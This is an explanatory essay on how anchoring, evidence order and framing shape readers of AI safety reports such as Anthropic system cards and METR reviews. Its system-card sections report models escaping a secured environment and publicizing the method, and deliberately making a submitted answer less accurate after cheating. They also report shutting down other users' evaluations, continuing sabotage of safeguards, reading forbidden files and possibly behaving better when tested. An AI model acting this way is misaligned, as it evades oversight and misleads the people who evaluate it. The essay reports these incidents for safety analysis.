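# Anchoring and Order Effects in AI Safety Evaluation Reports

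## When is a reader's judgment shaped by the report instead of the evidence?

A safety evaluation report presents test evidence about an AI system and a judgment of the risk it poses. People usually read these reports to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, buy or keep using. Psychology experiments show that people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which number they see first, which finding they read last and which words describe the result. Language models show some of the same tendencies. Hardly anyone has run such experiments on readers of AI safety reports, so the evidence comes mainly from studies of other people who review information and make a judgment, such as jurors, auditors and investors.

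### Writers and readers

The best-known safety evaluation report is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall level of risk across its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publishing risk reports with some redactions and to explaining in them whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. Under this framework, the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. Outside evaluators also write reports, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they publish detailed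 ones at least every quarter, with the findings, the supporting evidence and the main limitations.

Company leaders have the most direct power over a release. At OpenAI, a team of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation before the leadership decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded for transparency, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided first. They then sent their decision and the report on the model's capabilities to the board and to a body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the board received the conclusion and the evidence together.

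An external reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that assesses the developer's evidence and conclusion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an independent third party must review a risk report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

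Regulators are also readers, since California's SB 53 requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, by default every quarter. A customer's review team may receive a long package from a potential supplier and still not know which model the supplier tested or whether the results apply to the configuration on sale, as *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out. Journalists condense a long document into a news story with its own headline. People also increasingly ask language models to summarize or grade the document. A large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies text is called an LLM judge.

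### Anchoring, order and framing

Most of these readers start with the headline, meaning the score, risk label or conclusion that a report puts first or makes most prominent. If the headline is a number, it can act as an anchor, pulling the reader's later estimate toward it. Suppose one group of reviewers reads that an expert put the chance of serious misuse at 2%, works through the test results and settles on 5%. Another group reads the same results after seeing an expert estimate of 20% and settles on 14%. Researchers measure this pull with an anchoring index, which is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the anchors. Here that is 9 points divided by 18, or 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors.

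An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the sequence in which a reader sees the same evidence. In a primacy effect, the reader gives more weight to earlier evidence. A reviewer who first learns that a model refused nearly every dangerous request may then dismiss a later episode of deception as an oddity. In a recency effect, the reader gives more weight to later evidence, so the same reviewer, after reading about the deception last, would worry mostly about that.

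Framing means describing the same fact in different words or numbers. "The model refused 95% of harmful requests" and "the model answered 5% of harmful requests" describe the same result, but a reader may well find the second more alarming.

### What order should do to a belief

Two readers who disagree have not necessarily made a mistake. To call an order effect an error one needs a standard, and probability theory supplies it. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives, is easiest to follow in odds. The reader starts with some prior odds that the system is safe. Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the finding would be if the system were safe, divided by how probable it would be if the system were unsafe. The reader multiplies:

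posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of finding A × ratio of finding B

Suppose that a clean result from testers who attacked the model's safeguards is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, and that an episode of deception is half as likely. A reader who starts at even odds gets 1 × 4 × ½ = 2, or 2 to 1 odds that the system is safe, which is a probability of 67%. A reader who reads about the clean result first goes from 50% to 80% and then to 67%, while one who reads about the deception first goes from 50% to 33% and then to the same 67%.

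Findings often overlap, and the ratio for the later one must then account for the earlier one. The total is still the same in either order, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of both, as does the probability of B times the probability of A given B. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (2025) proves in general that swapping two pieces of evidence doesn't change the updated distribution, and contrasts this with the human mind, which is very sensitive to order. The blog post *Evidence Order Bias* applies the principle to a courtroom, where a rational judge should not care which party presents its evidence first.

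So a change of order alone should not change the verdict on a model. But this principle holds only if the two readers have the same information, and there are at least two ways they might not.

Order effects can arise when someone asks the reader questions as they read. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) models each question as a small experiment in which respondents reflect on their own beliefs. If they think the questions are related, their answer to one can inform their answer to the next, which produces order effects even when respondents follow Bayes's rule.

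The other reason order can be informative, and the more important one for safety reports, is that an author chose it. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* gives an example. "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice" makes Bob look kind, while the reverse order suggests that his visit made Alice ill. The two versions are logically identical, but speakers usually describe events in the order they happened, so a listener who draws a conclusion from the order is using real evidence. Similarly, a reviewer might reasonably suppose that the developer put a finding first because its staff thought it was the most important.

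Lin Cheng, Darren Roulstone and Andrew Van Buskirk compared the tone of the earliest sentences in company earnings announcements with the tone of the whole document (*Are Investors Influenced by the Order of Information in Earnings Press Releases?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Managers tended to put positive material early when the underlying news was good or when investors were too pessimistic about future earnings, and the researchers found no sign that managers did so to mislead. Share prices rose more when the good news came early. Returns kept moving in the same direction afterwards, which suggests that investors had given the order too little weight, since prices should have slipped back if investors had been fooled.

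The American Accounting Association describes research by Xuan Huang and colleagues in which investors overreacted to numbers in the headlines of earnings releases, apparently because they did not allow for managers' incentive to highlight a temporarily good result. This finding does not transfer directly to AI. Investors get new accounts every quarter and can punish a company that misled them, and American rules forbid managers to give their own profit measures more prominence than the standard ones. These checks may make the order of an earnings release more informative than the order of an AI developer's safety report.

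When an experimenter shuffles the evidence at random, its order carries no information, but participants usually don't know that. Some of what looks like bias in such a study may be the sensible habit of treating order as informative, applied where it no longer works.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, propose a similar standard for framing: two descriptions are equivalent in the relevant sense only if a listener can infer nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them. People rate ground beef more favourably when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". This can be reasonable, because "75% lean" may suggest that beef is typically less lean than that, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*.

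Readers can draw a reasonable inference from a report's wording and still end up with a false belief. Holmes and colleagues gave 597 American adults a short article on evidence that girls and boys do equally well at maths, then asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among readers who did not cite the key sentences as an influence, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading that boys do as well as girls. People who were better at picking up implied meanings were more likely to choose the group that the wording used as the standard. The sentence "The new model is as safe as its predecessor" has the same structure, and could lead readers to think the predecessor is safer than the tests show.

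### Counting the headline twice

A reader can reasonably shift their judgment toward a report's headline conclusion, because the developer has usually seen more evidence than it publishes, including unpublished tests, full transcripts and details it removed as too sensitive. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and nobody can reconstruct that judgment from the published scores.

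How much weight a reader should give a report's headline depends on what it adds to the findings the reader already has. *Screening off*, an explanatory entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a chain in which a claim gives rise to arguments for it, and those arguments give rise to expert belief. The experts' agreement is informative to someone who knows nothing else about the claim, but someone who already has all the arguments learns nothing further from it unless the experts had some other way of knowing whether the claim was true.

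Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a model is safe and judges that the findings favour safety by 3 to 1. The odds are now 3 to 1, so the reader is 75% confident that the model is safe. The report also has a "low risk" headline above the findings, which the author derived from those same findings. If the reader counts the headline as separate evidence, also worth 3 to 1, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and confidence to 90%. The estimated chance that the model is unsafe has fallen from 25% to 10% without any new evidence about the model. A committee that required 85% confidence would now approve the release.

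The correct ratio for the headline is how much more probable it is, given the findings, if the model is safe than if it is not. If the author would have written "low risk" either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader's belief that the model is safe should stay at 75%. If the headline also reflects unpublished tests worth 1.5 to 1, the odds should rise from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Counting the findings twice can also make a model seem less safe than the evidence supports. If findings worth 1 to 3 leave a 25% belief in safety, counting an alarming headline as another 1 to 3 lowers that belief to 10%.

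*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many participants failed to correct for signals that repeated the same underlying information, so their beliefs swung too far. The size of the bias varied a lot from person to person. The participants were not reading safety reports, but a reader of one could make the same mistake by treating the findings, the developer's summary and a news story based on that summary as three independent pieces of evidence. Counting each at 3 to 1 would put the reader at 27 to 1, or 96%.

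To discount a headline properly, readers need to know how far to trust its author, but reports often leave out the information they need to judge this. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for what access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in favourable results, so readers need this missing context.

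A reader can also let the summary replace the evidence. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), language models checked whether documents were up to date. When they also had an incomplete record to consult, several missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. When the prompt gave the record less authority or warned that it had gaps, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these faults, but their false alarms also returned. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other for each item. With only 24 pairs of documents, this is suggestive at best, but a hurried human reviewer could easily rely on an executive summary in the same way.

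### Score, decision and accuracy

Studies of anchoring and order effects measure different outcomes, so their results are easy to overinterpret. A report can shift a reader's score (such as a risk rating or probability), change a decision (such as whether to deploy), or make the reader's answers wrong more often.

The same average shift in scores can change few or many decisions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight language models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave a low earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random. With these prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by 0.254 on average, and its pass rate fell by 3.06 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell slightly less, by 0.233, but its pass rate fell by 8.91 points. A small shift can change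 many decisions when many scores are just above the pass mark. However, the researchers computed the decisions from the scores and ignored each model's separate accept-or-reject answer. A release committee does not compute its decision from a formula like this, so its decision could shift more or less than its ratings do.

In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado had 159 online participants read a criminal case and asked them separately for a probability of guilt and a verdict. Those who judged the evidence piece by piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts also shifted. Among those who judged each side's evidence as a set, order made no reliable difference to either measure. The piece-by-piece group still updated roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes, given their own ratings of each item, so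 the order had presumably changed how strong the items seemed to them.

This experiment could not measure accuracy because nobody knew the right answer. An order effect shows that at least one group weighed the evidence incorrectly, but not which one. To find that out, a study needs an answer key, which Kapetanovic and colleagues had for 219 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 classified 76.26% correctly on its own and 68.49% when the prompt included an earlier, wrong label. The researchers had made sure that the label was always wrong, so its influence could only lower accuracy. A correct label would probably have raised accuracy through the same influence.

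Safety verdicts can seldom be checked when they are made, because nobody yet knows whether the model will turn out to be safe. To measure their accuracy, an experimenter has to plant a known flaw in the file or use an old case whose outcome is now clear.

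## What do readers of published AI safety reports see first?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. A two-page executive summary appears near the front, followed by a seven-page table of contents, and the explanation of how Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour starts on page 52. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reads the system cards of new frontier models, says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that he skipped parts of this one. He also asked an older Claude model about it. Customers and journalists with less time probably skip far more, so it matters what Anthropic puts in the first few pages.

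### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, covers a model that the company decided not to release to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Readers first see a one-page abstract, which opens with the model's capabilities and its "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The abstract also announces the decision to restrict access, but it contains no risk rating.

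In the introduction, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "the best-aligned of any model that we have trained to date". In the next sentence, it warns that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning". The risk ratings come four pages later, where Anthropic calls the risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The alignment section begins on page 54, under a heading that highlights "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". Before describing any incidents, it repeats that the model is the best-aligned yet, this time "by a significant margin". Two sentences later, Anthropic adds that the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

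Anthropic reconciles these statements by comparing the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Similarly, a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for users to follow, and people are tempted to give it more freedom and less supervision.

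The incidents come next. A tester told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites unprompted. Another early version obtained the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer shouldn't be too accurate. A third was asked to stop one evaluation and took down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic says all the severe incidents involved early versions, and that attempts to hide rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions.

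A model can be both the "best-aligned" and the "greatest risk", because the two descriptions measure different things. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor, but each incident does three times as much damage. The expected harm is then 1.5 times as great. A committee deciding on a release needs to know the expected harm, but a reader who stops after the introduction's assessment of alignment has learned mainly how often the model misbehaves.

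The summary of key findings has a similar arrangement. A main bullet point reports that deception-related behaviours fell by more than half compared with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. An indented point below it reports that Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging its safeguards when outside testers began with a transcript in which the model was already doing so. Someone skimming the main points would miss this exception.

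Still, Anthropic put some of the bad news early in the document. On page 15, it admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. It also calls it "alarming" that the world seems on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

### What the executive summary leaves out

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a small group of trusted partners. A team at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the system card for these models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is most critical of Anthropic for reporting "quietly beneath a reassuring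 headline" the results that had become worse since earlier models. In Simula's three examples, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, was worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, and handled self-harm less well.

The criticism is only partly fair. The executive summary does mention "some regressions" in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. On hidden instructions, it reports that the model scored between two recent models on some tests and achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark. But it leaves out the result on safety research, which first appears on page 53. There, Anthropic explains that the testers started the model partway through a task, with a transcript that already contained actions aimed at compromising research.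 For this reason, Anthropic does not consider the result "actively dangerous". Simula's article leaves out this setup, so its readers could easily think that the model started the sabotage on its own.

The executive summary also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic writes that the model remains well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". On pages 50 and 51, METR describes a "preliminary evaluation" that included 38 of its hardest software tasks. These tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

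"Consistent with" is accurate but weak, because a test result can be consistent with a conclusion and still be almost as likely if the conclusion is false. METR also said that its view of the model's progress drew some support from a small amount of evidence Anthropic had given it, so a reader who treats METR's finding as fully independent confirmation would count some of Anthropic's evidence twice.

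The executive summary also omits a change in one of the risk ratings. In April, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview. In June, it rated this risk as "low but still not negligible". The summary explains which capability thresholds Anthropic thinks the model has reached, but the rating is on page 17.

Sometimes the public quickly finds a detail that a report's summary omits. The day after the release, Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared Jonathon Ready's discovery that Anthropic had disclosed it would, without telling users, make Fable 5 less effective at helping them develop frontier language models. Many people were furious. Mowshowitz complained that the disclosure was "buried" in the card, although it was in Section 1.5, only about 13 pages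 in. The executive summary mentioned only the safeguards for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, and the safeguard now visibly switches the user to another model. But this detail directly affected paying customers, and a caveat about the upper limit of METR's tests is much less likely to attract this much attention.

Simula found safety regressions comparable to Anthropic's in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and similar limitations in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its model compares with competitors and whether test material had leaked into the training data. Simula was assessing transparency and whether outsiders could verify the results, so its comparison does not show which company presents its limitations earliest.

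### "Low" or "very low"?

For about two weeks, the executive summary of the Fable 5 card also gave the wrong risk rating. In the June 11 version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the summary rated alignment risk as "low", while Section 2.4 rated it "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Alignment risk here means the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models will substantially contribute to serious harm. The June 11 change list doesn't mention the rating, so the error had presumably been there since the card came out on June 9. On June 25, Anthropic changed "low" to "very low" in the summary and noted that this was to match Section 2.4.

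The mistake made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was, so it seems unlikely to have been an attempt to reassure anyone. If the wrong word influenced readers, it probably made them slightly more cautious. The correction made the summary more reassuring, but it restored only half of the rating. The summary still omits "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", which readers need if they want to know whether risk is rising from one generation of models to the next. It says instead that the general release of Fable 5 has created new ways for harm to arise.

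Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different levels of risk. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who saw the uncorrected summary in June and the new one in September would have read "low" both times, and might well have missed that the risk rating had gone up. Neither summary attaches a probability to these words. A later section covers experiments on how people interpret them.

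The launch announcement could also have confused readers. In it, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low", referring to how the model acted in automated tests, while the rating in the card is about the overall risk of serious harm. The two can differ, as they do in the Mythos Preview card, but someone who read the announcement and then the uncorrected summary would have seen "low" in both and could have taken one as confirming the other.

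In the June summary, alignment risk came first in the paragraph on catastrophic risks. In September, when the rating was worse, it came last, after chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. This change could affect readers, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding the bad news. The September order matches the order of the detailed sections that follow, which was the same in June. Anthropic also began the September summary's paragraph on the alignment assessment by calling the model "a slight regression" from Opus 5, though an improvement on Mythos 5. In the same summary, it reported that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to reach.

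At least one reader seems to have corrected the mismatch before Anthropic did. In his overview of the executive summary, Mowshowitz wrote that he had "clarified" that the label was still "very low", and he included the comparison with earlier models. His readers got the right rating, but he did not tell them that the summary itself had a different label.

Mowshowitz also disagreed with some of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 did not significantly increase alignment risk over Mythos Preview, but he presumed that the risk was higher, since the new model is more capable and partly available to the public. Anthropic also concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological weapons, though it admitted that this judgment was much less clear than before. Mowshowitz thought the model had probably crossed the threshold that matters, whatever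 the technical definition. A prominent label evidently does not determine what an expert concludes after reading most of the document, but his example is weak evidence about people who read only the first few pages.

### What METR saw and what it concluded

External reviewers have much more time and access than most readers, but they usually receive the developer's conclusion along with the evidence. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments that a catastrophic risk is very low. It accepted the conclusion each time, but its reasons differed more from Anthropic's with each review.

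The earliest was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so it had access to both the company's verdict and an internal assessment of it.

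METR sought information beyond what it was given. Early on, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It followed up with questions, in writing and in interviews with key employees, about the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR reproduced the checklist in an appendix but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

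For each major claim, METR rated the information and the reasoning separately from its agreement with the claim, so readers can see when a reviewer accepts a conclusion despite problems with the argument. METR found significant problems in both the information and the reasoning for the overall conclusion, but agreed with it because the problems were not serious enough to overturn it. It only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious.

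An earlier version of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then revised the report in response to many of METR's comments, which reduced the count in the published review to 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR discloses this in a footnote. A reader who looks only at the ratings sees METR's assessment of the improved report, and could overestimate how strong Anthropic's argument was before METR reviewed it.

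METR also made much the same slip that Anthropic would make eight months later. It agrees that the risk is "low" in its executive summary, but "very low" in the body of the review. The professionals who write and check these documents apparently do not always notice the difference.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main concern was that the model might behave better when it recognizes it is being tested, which would make the alignment assessment less likely to detect misalignment. METR had also noticed some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It said its confidence in the conclusion rested partly on the model having already been in public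 use for weeks without major incidents.

The gap between the argument and the verdict was wider in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

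METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely solely on the evidence in the report. It still agreed, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A journalist could accurately report either that METR agreed with Anthropic or that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and the two stories would give readers very different impressions.

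Weeks without a visible incident after a release are evidence that a model is safe, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose an unsafe model had a 10% chance of causing a visible incident each week, and a safe model had no chance. The probability of four weeks without an incident would be about 66% for the unsafe model and 100% for the safe one, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. If serious harm would take longer to appear, the ratio would be even closer to 1. METR also had other evidence, so this calculation does not show that its conclusion was wrong.

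METR's agreement with Anthropic does not show anchoring either. METR may have accepted the "very low" rating three times because the risk was very low. It also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that it did not simply defer to the company. But readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether METR would have chosen the same rating if Anthropic's draft had said "moderate" or given no rating.

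In both 2026 reviews, METR changed how it presented its findings. It published one review of the report as originally received and another that covered Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix describing the differences. It recommended that readers use the original review, which shows how well Anthropic had argued its case before METR helped improve it. The disadvantage is that readers interested in the current report have to work out which criticisms still apply.

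### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also has its own model review its assessments. In the Anthropic card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "Claude's review of this assessment" starts on page 101, two pages after the key findings on alignment begin and two pages before the behavioural evidence. The Anthropic card from September has a section with the same title in the same position. People who read these cards in order therefore see Anthropic's conclusions, then a review by a model Anthropic trained, before the detailed test results.

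Putting the review there could help readers if it alerts them to weaknesses to look for in the results. But if Claude saw only the assessment and not the test records behind it, readers who treat its opinion as independent would count the same evidence twice.

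## How strongly does a first number pull human estimates?

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100 (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. The anchoring index, which is the gap between the median estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, is therefore 20/55, or about 0.36. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

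The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so its effect on people's estimates is easy to classify as an error. A safety review is different because the first number usually comes from people who have studied the model.

An anchor can also come from the estimator's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

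Tversky and Kahneman thought the same habit leads people to underestimate the chance that a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail. People start from the small chance that any one part will fail and don't raise it enough. Suppose a system has 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 2% chance. The chance of at least one failure is about 33%, but someone who has just read 20 ratings of 2% could easily guess much less.

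### Three explanations

Psychologists have three main explanations for anchoring, which have different implications for a safety review.

The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. The estimator starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away in steps until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a reviewer would accept any figure from 3% to 10% for the chance of serious misuse. They will stop at 3% if they start at 1%, and at 10% if they start at 20%.

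Under the insufficient adjustment model, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 898 people. In one experiment, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that gave half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after the high hints. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds but made little difference to the anchoring effect, which was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without. Across the four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

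Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the theory is wrong, though they think a version in which people adjust back and forth might survive. A defender could reply that the theory doesn't specify how long adjustment takes, so it might be over within a second. Some evidence also supports the theory. In an experiment with 1,968 participants, reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, anchors had more influence when people were under mental load, as one would expect if moving away from an anchor takes effort.

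Another explanation, called selective accessibility, is that the anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they recall facts that would support it, and they still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. A reviewer who has just considered a 20% chance of misuse would remember the attacks that got past the model's safeguards, while one who has considered 2% would remember the refusals.

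If selective accessibility explains anchoring, asking people to compare the answer with the anchor, as Tversky and Kahneman did, should make the effect stronger than merely mentioning the number. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 29 studies of damages and prison sentences. The comparison question made no difference in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor. In studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with the question, but the difference could have been due to chance. Röseler and colleagues (2025) go further and describe selective accessibility as falsified, citing failed replications. But Yu, Yuan and colleagues, in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect* (2026), argue from eye movements that both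 processes occur.

The third explanation, scale distortion, is that the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe. After thinking about 20%, a reviewer may feel that 5% is very small and write down 8% to express the same level of concern. Some studies of civil cases fit this explanation. Mock jurors awarded more money when plaintiffs demanded more, but they didn't think the plaintiffs had suffered more harm. However, a test by Bystranowski and colleagues was inconclusive. They expected anchors to matter less on scales with fixed limits. One of their two groups of studies showed this pattern and the other showed the opposite, but neither result was reliable.

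Anchoring seems to depend on how people give their answers. When Röseler and colleagues had participants mark distances between cities on a line instead of typing a number, high anchors led to lower estimates. When participants chose between two possible answers, there was no reliable anchoring, though only 60 people took part. *Perceptual anchoring effects* reports that anchors changed both how people tended to respond and how sensitive they were to what they were judging, so scale distortion may be only part of the explanation.

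If scale distortion is the main cause, a developer's low estimate might lower the probability a reviewer reports without changing their vote on deployment. Selective accessibility would be more worrying, because the reviewer could overlook alarming findings and carry that mistake into every later judgment. No single theory explains all the results, and the mechanism may differ between tasks.

### Random numbers and relevant ones

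*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person shown a high anchor would give a higher estimate than a random person shown a low anchor about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. But it varied greatly between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

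The anchoring index, which is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between their anchors, varies by question. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers repeated several classic psychology experiments with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people. Participants who read that the distance from San Francisco to New York was more than 1,500 miles gave an average estimate of about 2,850 miles, while those who read that it was less than 6,000 miles gave an average of about 3,990, for an index of 0.25. For the height of Mount Everest, anchors of 2,000 and 45,500 feet led to average estimates of about 11,800 and 34,500 feet, for an index of 0.52.

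These anchors were true statements about the answer, although not very helpful ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found evidence that obviously random numbers had a smaller effect or none, as did numbers that people merely happened to see before making an estimate. In a real example of such an incidental anchor, the price of one car at a classic car auction seemed to influence bids on the next. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychology research, calculates an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations from 1,477 sales. Even this anchor was somewhat relevant, since both prices were for classic cars.

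*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay for goods or accept for selling them. It noted that early experiments also found strong and consistent anchoring, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

The 1,968-person metastudy varied the anchors directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Anchors had more influence when they were more extreme or more informative about the answer. In a separate experiment, *Age similarities in the anchoring effect in emotion intensity judgment*, relevant anchors moved people's ratings of the strength of emotions by 15.06 points and irrelevant ones by 10.47.

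Relevance made less difference in the legal studies. Among those that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.52 standard deviations for irrelevant numbers, such as a prison term suggested by a journalist, and 0.59 for relevant ones, such as awards in similar cases. That gap could be due to chance. Lawyers and judges apparently have trouble ignoring even irrelevant numbers.

A developer's risk estimate is relevant and plausible, so it will probably influence a reviewer more than a random number would. Part of that influence is reasonable, since the developer may know more than the reviewer, but most anchoring experiments with relevant numbers do not measure how much of it is reasonable.

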